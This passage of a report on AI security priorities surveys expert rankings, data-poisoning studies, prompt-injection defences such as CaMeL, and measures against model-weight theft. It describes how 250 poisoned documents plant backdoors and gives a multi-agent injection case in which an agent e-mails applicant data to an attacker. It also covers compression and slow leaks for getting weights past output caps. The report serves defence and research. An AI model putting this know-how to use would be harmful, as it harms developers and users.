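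The count of existing efforts also treats every project above the minimum size as equal, so a chipmaker with hundreds of engineers counts the same as a small research team. The researchers could count only the efforts they could find. Governments and companies do much of their security work in secret, so subjects such as intelligence sharing or deterrence may look more neglected than they are. Gekker and colleagues made informal inquiries to reduce this problem, and they say that the count influenced the overall prioritisation less than importance or effort did.

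### What a cheap priority looks like

The proposed hub would be a free online collection of AI security tools, guides and training material, with a note on what each is good for and when somebody last checked it. It would link to existing attack databases instead of building new ones, and include a "Start here" page for programmers who want to build something with AI safely without becoming security experts. Gekker and colleagues think one person or a small team could start it. They suggest leaving heavier work, such as testing the listed tools independently, until the hub has users and funding.

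The taxonomy would be an agreed set of terms, including ambiguous ones such as "AI security" and "alignment", which can mean that a system serves its user or that it serves society. The suggested projects include a glossary in the style of Wikipedia, workshops for researchers from different fields, a survey of how people use the terms, and tests of whether the new definitions help people understand. The authors warn against fixing the terms too early, because some disputes over wording reflect disagreements about ideas.

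Both projects seem worth doing, though neither would stop an attack by itself. They also can't use much money. Someone with $50 million could build the hub, pay for the glossary and have nearly all of it left. First place on the cost-effectiveness list doesn't help decide how to spend the rest, because the formula measures the value of one more effort but not how quickly that value runs out.

### Who might profit

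Several of the people who wrote the agenda work for companies that could gain from it, and a disclosure at the front links those companies to seven of the 18 areas. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. Lahav and Nevo founded it and own shares. The disclosure lists four recommendations that match Irregular's services: specifications for top-level red teaming, audits, public-private partnerships and security standards. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure links his company to the recommendations on agent permissions, formal verification and risk management for agents.

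Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The invited experts gave the scores, but the researchers recruited them partly through their professional networks and compiled most of the list of projects that the experts rated.

RAND responded with an independent review. It chose reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome, gave them the full disclosure statement, and asked them to look for features of the method that might favour the authors' companies and for recommendations that went beyond the evidence. This is a better safeguard than disclosure alone, but it can't show how a different group of experts would have voted, which could matter a good deal with only 14 participants. In the authors' favour, the one project they left off the cost-effectiveness list was audits, which Irregular sells.

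### Surveys that rank dangers

Two larger surveys are easy to confuse with these rankings, but they ask which dangers are worst and not which work to fund.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study in which 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The five risks they rated most severe were AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

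"AI security vulnerabilities and attacks" was one of the 24 risks and isn't among the top five. This doesn't show that protecting AI systems matters less than the risks above it, because a single piece of security work can reduce several risks at once, and a list of separate risks doesn't capture that. For example, if a criminal group stole a model and used it for a cyberattack, the harm would naturally fall under weapons and cyberattacks, although better protection of the model's weights would have prevented it.

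The panel also estimated the risks if organisations made practical, affordable efforts to reduce them. Even then, it gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, including those from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks. These estimates come closer to a judgement about tractability, but they cover all affordable measures together, so they can't help anyone choose between encrypted chips and background checks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and MIT says the bank did not influence the data or the conclusions.

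*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the other survey, of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Asked for the top three threats from advanced AI, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Vulnerabilities in AI systems and the gradual handing over of decisions to AI each got 39%.

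These respondents thought the biggest gaps in defence were institutional, and named slow responses, legal frameworks and poor coordination ahead of technical shortcomings. That fits the high rankings of deterrence and information sharing in the 2026 agenda. But people who have spent their careers in government are more likely to notice its failings than technical problems, such as the fact that chips can't yet keep a model's weights encrypted at full speed. The survey also ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, so the survey doesn't record what these officials now think about agents that escape their tests.

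### Where the two rankings agree

A single rating can change the order at the top of either ranking, so the exact places deserve little weight. The two groups of experts largely reached the same conclusion about security engineering, and that agreement is more informative because they answered different questions and their scores were calculated differently.

Confidential computing is the clearest example of an area that ranked high in importance but lower once researchers took its difficulty into account. It tied for seventh in importance among the 76 areas in the 2025 survey and came fourth in the 2026 agenda, and it dropped in both studies when effort was considered. Protecting weights and stopping a model from copying itself out followed the same pattern. Weight protection scored 4.50 for importance and 3.25 for tractability in 2025, and in 2026 it came eighth for importance with a cost-effectiveness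 of 0.03. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI, co-authored the agenda and is thanked by O'Brien and colleagues for his feedback on their survey. Still, the conclusion that this engineering is important and slow doesn't depend on any one person's ratings, and the 2026 raters were unusually close to unanimous on confidential computing.

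Both groups also rated supervising AI agents highly. Agent monitoring ranked fourth in 2025. In 2026, agent permissions ranked third for importance, and risk management for agents made both lists.

The biggest difference comes from the design of the studies. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and governance, so a deterrence strategy, intelligence sharing or background checks could not have appeared in their results, however highly respondents valued them. The 2025 survey is therefore not evidence that technical work matters more than policy. The 2026 agenda compares the two and ranks government actions first and second for importance, but the leads are tiny. The deterrence strategy finished 0.89 points ahead of agent permissions, on a scale where one person changing their mind can move a score by 10 points.

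The rankings also disagree about tests of dangerous capabilities, and this is harder to explain. Such tests took three of the top five places in 2025, but none of the 18 areas in the 2026 agenda is devoted to them, although Gekker and colleagues include them in their definition of AI security. The difference is more likely to reflect who was asked than a belief at the workshop that enough people were already doing this work. Most of the 2025 respondents were machine learning researchers, who routinely test models, while 11 of the 14 people at the workshop had a background in cybersecurity. A belief that enough people were doing the work could not explain why the tests are also missing from the importance list, because existing efforts count only towards cost-effectiveness.

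## Which methods of computer security work on AI models?

Computer security has an established routine for dealing with flaws in software. Red teams attack a program to find flaws, outsiders report others, sometimes for a cash reward, and the maker sends out a fix. For a few critical programs, engineers also prove mathematically that certain failures can't happen. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018 that AI developers consider borrowing these methods. Most of the routine works well enough on the computers around a model, but it works less well on the model itself, mainly because a model's flaws are harder to fix.

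### Why a model is hard to patch

A bug in an ordinary program is a mistake in particular lines of code. Suppose a shop's website lets customers read each other's orders by changing a number in the web address. A programmer can find the line that should check who is asking, correct it and send the correction to every shop that uses the program. The attack then fails every time, and anyone can confirm the fix by repeating the attack.

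An AI model has no such line. If an office agent forwards invoices because a stranger's e-mail tells it to, its developer can train the model on thousands of similar e-mails in which the correct response is to ignore the hidden instruction. The model will then probably obey such instructions less often, but the developer can only measure how often it still obeys them, and only on the e-mails the developer has tried. A message that used to work every time might now work one time in fifty, and a reworded version might work one time in five.

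Models that share no code can still fail in the same way. Gekker and colleagues expect AI agents trained on similar data to have the same blind spots and be vulnerable to the same hostile inputs. They conclude that a second agent checking the first one's work is a weaker safeguard than a second person would be.

Further training can also undo an earlier fix. Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that relatively few training examples can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. That research concerns deliberate removal, but developers also retrain their own models and have to check after each round that earlier fixes still work.

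*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the usual defences against prompt injection by where they act. Developers can train the model to give less weight to instructions it finds in documents. They can also run the documents through a filter that tries to remove instructions, mark the untrusted text to make it stand out, or repeat the user's task after it. These defences are fairly easy to add to an existing product, but they depend on what a model has learned, so they offer no guarantee. Many published defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes clever prompting and extra training as still vulnerable to such attackers.

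### Red teaming

Red teaming ordinary software or an AI company's servers produces a list of vulnerabilities for the owner to fix. Red teaming a model produces a collection of prompts that worked and an estimate of how hard they were to find. These results are useful for comparing two models or deciding whether a model is ready for release. But blocking the prompts that worked adds little security if a patient attacker can find similar ones.

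One response is to test continuously, which Gekker and colleagues suggest may be more valuable than holding occasional exercises. They point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every working reactor. They also recommend "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that the defenders learn from each attack as it happens. They want governments to run some of the tests, because governments know from their own intelligence how foreign spies operate.

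The agenda's second most cost-effective area, specifications for top-level red teaming, addresses a gap in the market. Companies can already hire red teams that imitate criminals, and some that imitate quite capable institutions, but according to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial service can fully imitate the best-funded state attackers. An AI company that passes a commercial test may therefore overestimate its security.

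A state might spend years recruiting an employee or looking for a flaw that no one else knows about. A red team doesn't have years, so one solution is for the company to give it an employee's login, the kind of network access that an unknown flaw would provide, entry to the building and full knowledge of how the system works. The exercise then shows what a state could do once inside.

The specification would also have to prevent companies from making the test too easy. A company could hire a small team for a short time, forbid most of its tactics and still claim to have passed. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the specification to state how many person-years of expert work and how much money an exercise needs. It should allow the testers to run malicious code, deceive staff and try to enter buildings, sometimes without the security department knowing. It would also set deadlines for repairs,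 for instance two weeks for urgent flaws and four for serious ones, and require another test to check the repairs.

Those deadlines make sense for a badly configured server but would make little sense for a model that obeys one hidden instruction in fifty, since nobody knows how to get that rate to zero in two weeks. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the proposed exercises mainly involve stealing weights and methods or sabotaging important computing jobs, and those attacks largely go through ordinary computers and people.

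Evidence that the exercises would reduce break-ins is missing. In their section on audits, Gekker and colleagues, some of whom sell security assessments, ask for studies of basic questions that are still open: whether such assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same verdict, and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

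Red teams are unlikely to find a backdoor that an attacker has planted through data poisoning. Poisoning once seemed impractical because modern training sets are so large. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, and even that is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

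The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output was visibly breaking down.

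The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had needed 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In some smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, so that a model would answer harmful questions if the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

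The study has important limits, most of which the researchers point out themselves:

- The largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.
- Producing gibberish is a nuisance, and Anthropic, in its own account of the study, notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safeguards.
- The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

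### From a web page to a finished model

The 250 documents also have to get into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely this is if the attacker simply posts comments on other people's websites. They looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that supplies much of the text for training language models. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. When they put test comments into copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove spam, foreign languages and bad writing. The chance that a comment on a random page reaches the training set is the product of the three:

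0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To plant 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting software.

The attack is probably harder than the calculation suggests. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may have less effect than 250 documents. Moderators may also delete strange comments. Some developers have an AI system rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes gibberish attacks, but that about two-thirds of planted claims, such as "this company's planes are safer", keep their meaning.

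It is also unclear whether the effects of poisoning last longer in larger or smaller models. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company to its rival, such as Boeing to Airbus, and then gave them ordinary assistant training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, an attack that made an agent issue one fixed command succeeded more often as model size increased from 600 million to 4 billion parameters.

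The two results may be compatible. Assistant training covers many everyday opinions and could remove a bias, but it is unlikely to contain a rare trigger phrase, so it may leave a backdoor in place. This is only a guess, and neither study tested a model close to the size of a frontier model. Still, developers can no longer count on clean data to dilute poisoned data enough to make it harmless. Experts ranked the detection of poisoned data low in May 2025, five months before the 250-document result. That is a reason to think its importance score is now too low, though not that the work has become easier.

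### Reporting flaws when there is no patch

The custom of telling a software maker about a flaw before publishing it works because the maker can release a patch first. Once users have installed the patch, publication does little harm and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

When a researcher privately reports a flaw in a model, the waiting period before publication has no natural end. The researcher may also not know whom to tell, since a prompt that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' models too. Brundage and colleagues asked whether people should presume AI systems are vulnerable until someone proves them secure, which might make private reports unnecessary. This seems about right for prompt injection, because finding another sentence that fools an agent adds little to what is known, and a company that deploys agents should assume such sentences exist.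 But if a researcher finds that a chatbot reveals other customers' conversations, the fault is probably in the ordinary software around the model, and reporting it privately before publication works as well as ever.

Whether publishing an attack helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on which side acts last. Anthropic calls data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to plant the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. It also argues that the figure of 250 documents is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any text into the training set. In prompt injection, the attacker acts last, because they can study the finished product and keep trying.

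Researchers don't yet agree on how much to publish. Souly and colleagues described their attack but withheld code and data that might make it easier to carry out. Less than a year later, Graf and colleagues released their code, though they had inserted their comments only into stored copies of web pages to avoid harming real users.

### Bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. For ordinary software, the first person to report a bug gets the money, and once the company fixes it nobody can claim for it again. With an AI model, it is hard to say what counts as one flaw. If a company paid for every prompt that got past its safeguards, one person could be paid repeatedly for rewording the same trick. It makes more sense to pay for rare and informative findings, such as a single method that gets the model to answer a long list of forbidden questions. The company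 can then use the method to improve its safeguards in general, though it can't rule out that someone will find another.

Bounties also need someone to fund them. Brundage and colleagues raised the possibility that governments or charities could do so where no vendor will, for instance for the free software that much of machine learning runs on. That software has ordinary bugs that ordinary patches can fix, so it may be the easiest place for bounties to help. None of the 18 areas in the 2026 agenda is about bounties.

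Outside researchers also need to know that the company won't take them to court. Brundage and colleagues mention that disclosure schemes in computer security often protect researchers from legal action by vendors. This protection, called a safe harbour, matters more for AI than for much other software. A researcher can install an ordinary program on her own computer and attack it there. But if a company only offers its model as an online service, she has to attack it on the company's servers, by sending the kind of request that its terms of use probably forbid. The company could close her account, and she might worry that it would sue her.

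A safe harbour would normally come with conditions, such as reporting flaws privately first and leaving other people's data alone. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or the owner of a website, who may object if a researcher uses the site to test whether a web page can fool an agent. Extending the legal definition of hacking to data poisoning, an idea from 2018, could make it a crime to plant a harmless test sentence on a website to see whether it ends up in a model, unless the law included an exception for research.

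The 2026 agenda has no separate area for safe harbours either. That is a pity, since they would be cheap compared with almost everything else on the list. They would also bring in testers the company didn't choose, whereas a hired red team works for the company whose product it tests.

### Separating instructions from data

Database programmers once had a problem much like prompt injection. If a website pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, the visitor could type a command instead of a name, and the database would carry it out. Trying to recognise suspicious text helped only a little. Sending the command and the visitor's text separately solved the problem where programmers did it, because the database then never treated the text as a command.

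Defence by design applies this idea to AI agents. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published a system called CaMeL, which splits an agent into two models and a piece of ordinary software. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague:

1. The "privileged" model sees the user's request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, have them summarised, send the summary to this colleague.
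2. The software runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them where the privileged model can't read them.
3. The "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks where the data came from and whether the rules allow it to go there.

If someone hides an instruction in the notes, only the quarantined model reads it. The instruction may spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Unlike defences that rely on a model's judgement, control-flow integrity doesn't weaken when an attacker thinks of better wording.

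*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, with little loss of performance on the tasks. CaMeL does make the system somewhat less useful, because the privileged model has to plan without looking at the data. A request such as "do whatever the e-mail from my boss asks" is hard to handle safely, since the plan would have to come from the e-mail.

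The guarantee also doesn't prevent every attack. A hidden instruction can still make the summary false. It might also change the data that goes into a permitted step. Preventing that takes good rules about which data may go where, and somebody has to write them for each organisation. CaMeL writes its plans in restricted Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds that some features of that language make it hard to analyse in advance where information will flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

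CaMeL doesn't defend against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The 2025 survey's joint score for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection may therefore combine a problem that has a promising engineering solution (prompt injection) with one that doesn't.

### When one agent calls another

Many companies now build systems in which one agent directs several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system isn't secure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

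The test system had three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One searched a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack, an office chat service. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to e-mail the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the text from the database as untrusted and didn't change their plans. But the coordinator then put the summary, which included the hidden instruction, into its order to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the order because it treated the coordinator as its user. It followed the hidden instruction as part of the order, sending the summary to Julie and also e-mailing it to the attacker.

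The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They also show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask the agents to do, any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted data source lacks the guarantee, even if each agent has it.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels for exchanging messages, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent plans only from the instructions. On tests the researchers adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

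The small difference between 0.2% and 0.0% matters, as the job applicant case shows. The 0.2% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker would choose the kind that gets through. The 0.0% is supported by an argument that a whole class of attack can't work. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested and tended to shrink as models became more capable. If that trend continues, future agents will lose less usefulness to the defence. The experiments used no rules about where data may go, so they don't measure how well such rules would stop the remaining attacks.

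In another experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues tried a known attack on a similar system five times, and CaMeL stopped it every time. Five attempts are very few, since an attack that worked a third of the time would still fail all five about one time in eight. Confidence in CaMeL here has to come from its design, which keeps the agent under attack from seeing the hidden text when it makes its plan.

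### Proving what the surroundings allow

Formal verification goes further by replacing the argument with a mathematical proof. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, not just the cases someone has tested.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed properties one might want to prove about an AI system: that it pursues the goals its makers specified, that an attacker can't change those goals, and that there is a limit to how badly hostile inputs can deceive it. The doubts at their workshop about such proofs were well founded, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it proves, and nobody can write down exactly what it means for a model to be helpful. Even where such a statement exists, the number of situations to check grows so fast with the size of the system that proofs become impractical.

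The 2026 agenda avoids most of these difficulties by leaving the model out of the proof. Gekker and colleagues propose to prove properties of the networks, operating software and logs around the model, assuming the model might try anything. One of their projects is a network that can't send out more than a set amount of data. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the limit is a gigabyte a day, an agent would need nearly three years to smuggle them out, however clever it was. Other projects would guarantee that one agent can't communicate with another, that nobody can tamper with the record of what agents did, or that a program rewritten by an AI system does exactly what the original did.

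Gekker and colleagues give two reasons why this may now be practical. First, proofs about software have always taken a great deal of expert labour, and AI systems that write code could do much of it. Second, a company that runs agents in its own data centre has less need to keep their traffic private from itself, so it can inspect the traffic in ways that a cloud provider with many customers can't. The first is a forecast, and formal verification still scored poorly for cost-effectiveness in the agenda.

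A proof about the surroundings also leaves many risks unaddressed. An agent that stays within its upload limit can still send one disastrous e-mail, so the company also needs rules about which actions the agent may take. The hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. As with boundary laundering, a property that holds for each part may not hold for the whole. Even if a proof shows that no single agent can send out more than a gigabyte a day, a hundred agents can together send a hundred gigabytes unless the engineers set the limit for the entire data centre.

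## What would stop a model's weights from being stolen?

Engineers would cap a data centre's outgoing traffic mainly to protect the model's weights. Specialists name the weights more often than any other asset because nobody can undo their theft. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can cancel, a stolen model keeps working for whoever has the file. The thief also escapes every safeguard the developer runs on its own servers, such as request filters, monitoring and account bans.

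*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, focused on weights partly because a model costs so much more to make than to misuse. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND estimated that the computing for a model's answers costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND also thought weights were easier to guard than training methods or a model's design, because the weights fill terabytes and most people who work with them never need to read the file itself.

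### RAND's attackers and levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. The study describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. They range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins and military takeover. Some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device cost $180.

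The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each route against an average technology company. Probably only states could use eight of the routes, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

Each security level is defined by the attackers it should stop, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
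|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying weights hard, two independent layers of security |
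| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can each run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, although RAND's researchers consider them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

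The layers give their full combined protection only if they fail independently. If each of eight layers fails half the time, independently of the others, an attacker gets through all eight one time in 256. But if a spy agency recruits an administrator who can switch off six of them, it gets through the remaining two one time in four.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The higher levels are therefore informed guesswork.

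### Which level do companies meet?

RAND's researchers concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for an SL5 data centre that its authors think engineers could build today with proven technology. The data centre would do a narrower job than a company's normal one, running only models that are already trained, with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. They recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

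The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants to cover more of a company's work, including training. In its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group plans for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could put it in place within six months of deciding to. This timeline is more optimistic than Gekker and colleagues' estimate of at least five years, but it is a goal rather than a forecast.

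There is less evidence about the level companies meet now. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI companies' current best practices fall short of SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3, but this is at best a rough judgement. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company needs about a year to defend itself against moderately sophisticated attackers, which suggests they didn't think companies could do so yet in July 2026.

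The companies' plans were modest too, at least in 2025. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for a think tank called the Institute for Progress (IFP), Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for a model that made mass-casualty attacks substantially easier. OpenAI had not committed to specific measures for a comparable model. In the same year, Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a report circulating in the White House that described all the new American AI data centres as open to Chinese spies.

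A company that claims to meet a security level is mostly assessing itself, because RAND's researchers did not intend their lists of measures to be a complete standard or a set of compliance rules. More formal standards are being developed. The programme for a July 2026 NIST workshop included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the task force's draft (NIST, 2026). That month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) also released *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft on security gaps in AI data centres, for public comment.

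### Confidential computing, step by step

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network. But a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and at that moment anyone who controls the computer's operating system can copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. A typical system works like this:

1. **Isolation.** The chip sets aside an area of memory that no other program can read, including the operating system.
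2. **Encryption in use.** The chip encrypts data before it leaves the protected area and decrypts it only inside. Someone who taps the wires between chips gets nothing readable.
3. **Attestation.** The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs it with a secret key built in at the factory, and sends it to a separate key server.
4. **Release of keys.** The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected area can open.

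If an administrator changes the software so that it saves a copy of the weights, the fingerprint changes too and the key never arrives. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024 they thought it would be feasible soon but was not yet ready for everyday use.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved software has a bug that lets an attacker read the weights by sending a carefully crafted request, the chip will still attest to that software. Whoever controls the list of approved programs can also approve a malicious one, so the company has to guard that list as carefully as the weights.

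Operations that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, one approved operation could copy part of the model into a temporary store, and another could send out whatever is in that store. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products can't prevent it. One possible remedy is a chip that checks the order of operations as well as the operations themselves. Another is to allow only a small number of large operations that engineers have verified in advance, individually and in combination.

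An AI chip works alongside a general-purpose processor. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on that processor's protected area, so a flaw there could expose weights on the AI chip. Makers of commercial chips also don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks, which is a serious omission if the attacker might be a technician in the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can shut out the host computer by themselves and resist tampering. They advise AI companies to approach chipmakers while the designs can still change, because such features take years to develop.

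### A box that only answers

Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that can sign a payment with a key but have no command for revealing it. RAND's researchers recommended developing a similar device for AI models.

The developer would encrypt the finished weights so that only a tamper-resistant hardware module could decrypt them. The module would take in a user's request as text, do all the calculations inside its casing, and output text. It would offer no command for reading or copying the weights, even to the developer's staff. If someone drilled into the casing, the module would erase its keys, making the encrypted weights useless.

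A weight module would do a single job, so it would be less flexible than confidential computing, which protects any program the company has approved, but there would be much less to check. The 2026 RAND design applies similar reasoning to a whole building. It leaves out every feature the job doesn't need, formally verifies the most critical parts, and connects separate zones with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction.

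Nobody can simply buy a sealed module for model weights like the ones banks use for their keys. A bank's key is tiny, and signing a payment takes little computation. A frontier model takes up terabytes and runs on many chips at once, so the sealed module might have to be a rack or a room that encloses all the cables between the chips.

Training is a bigger problem because it constantly changes the weights. Researchers who study how a model works also need to look inside it. A module therefore suits finished models, and the company would still need other protection in the months before a model is finished.

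Answers can leak information as well. If the module took slightly longer to answer some requests than others, an attacker could learn something about the model from the timing, so RAND's SL5 measures include taking the same time over every answer. The module would also have to withhold details that some AI services provide, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, because attackers can use these for model extraction.

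### How long does it take to smuggle out a model?

A cap on outgoing data works because weights are so large. The time a thief needs to get them all out is

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bits per second

A model with a trillion weights at one byte (8 bits) each is 8 trillion bits. Stealing all of it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

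A thief can shorten this time by compressing the file. Many developers already run models at 4 bits per weight with little loss of quality, and compressing the file to that level would cut the time in half. A thief can also accept a greater loss of quality than a company with paying customers can, and could repair some of it with further training. Nobody knows exactly how far a thief could compress the weights, so the last column of the table is hypothetical.

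| Outgoing limit | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight | If a thief could shrink the 8-bit file 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 6 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 58 days |

The defence is also weaker against a patient attacker. A spy agency willing to spend years on an operation can wait 93 days, and a slow leak is easier to hide in normal traffic than a fast one. The limit has to be low enough that the model is out of date before the last piece arrives, or at least that the defenders have a good chance of noticing the leak.

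Whether a company can work within such a limit depends on how it uses the model. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, or 32 bits. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, 1 megabit a second is enough for about 600 people at once. That could suit a research group whose staff read text on a screen. A service with a million people online at once needs 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief who could use 1% of that would have the uncompressed weights in six days.

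This may explain what RAND's researchers call a heated debate over output limits. Some of their experts thought the limits would be extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first view for a company's internal research and the second for a popular chatbot.

Thiergart and colleagues apply the limit to "weight enclaves", small areas inside an already isolated network where the weights are kept. They want physical equipment to enforce it, because an attacker who took over the software could raise a limit set in software. The limit in their draft would make it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. At 1 megabit a second, one exchange could take three months.

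One tentative suggestion is to carry the updates between sites every day on encrypted drives, though its proponents acknowledge that training this way may be infeasible. The drives also create a new theft risk, because a pocket-sized drive can hold a trillion bytes. Encryption helps only if the thief can't also get the key.

### Stealing the method instead

Output limits do almost nothing to protect training methods. A 5,000-character description of a method is 40,000 bits, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection can send in 0.04 seconds.

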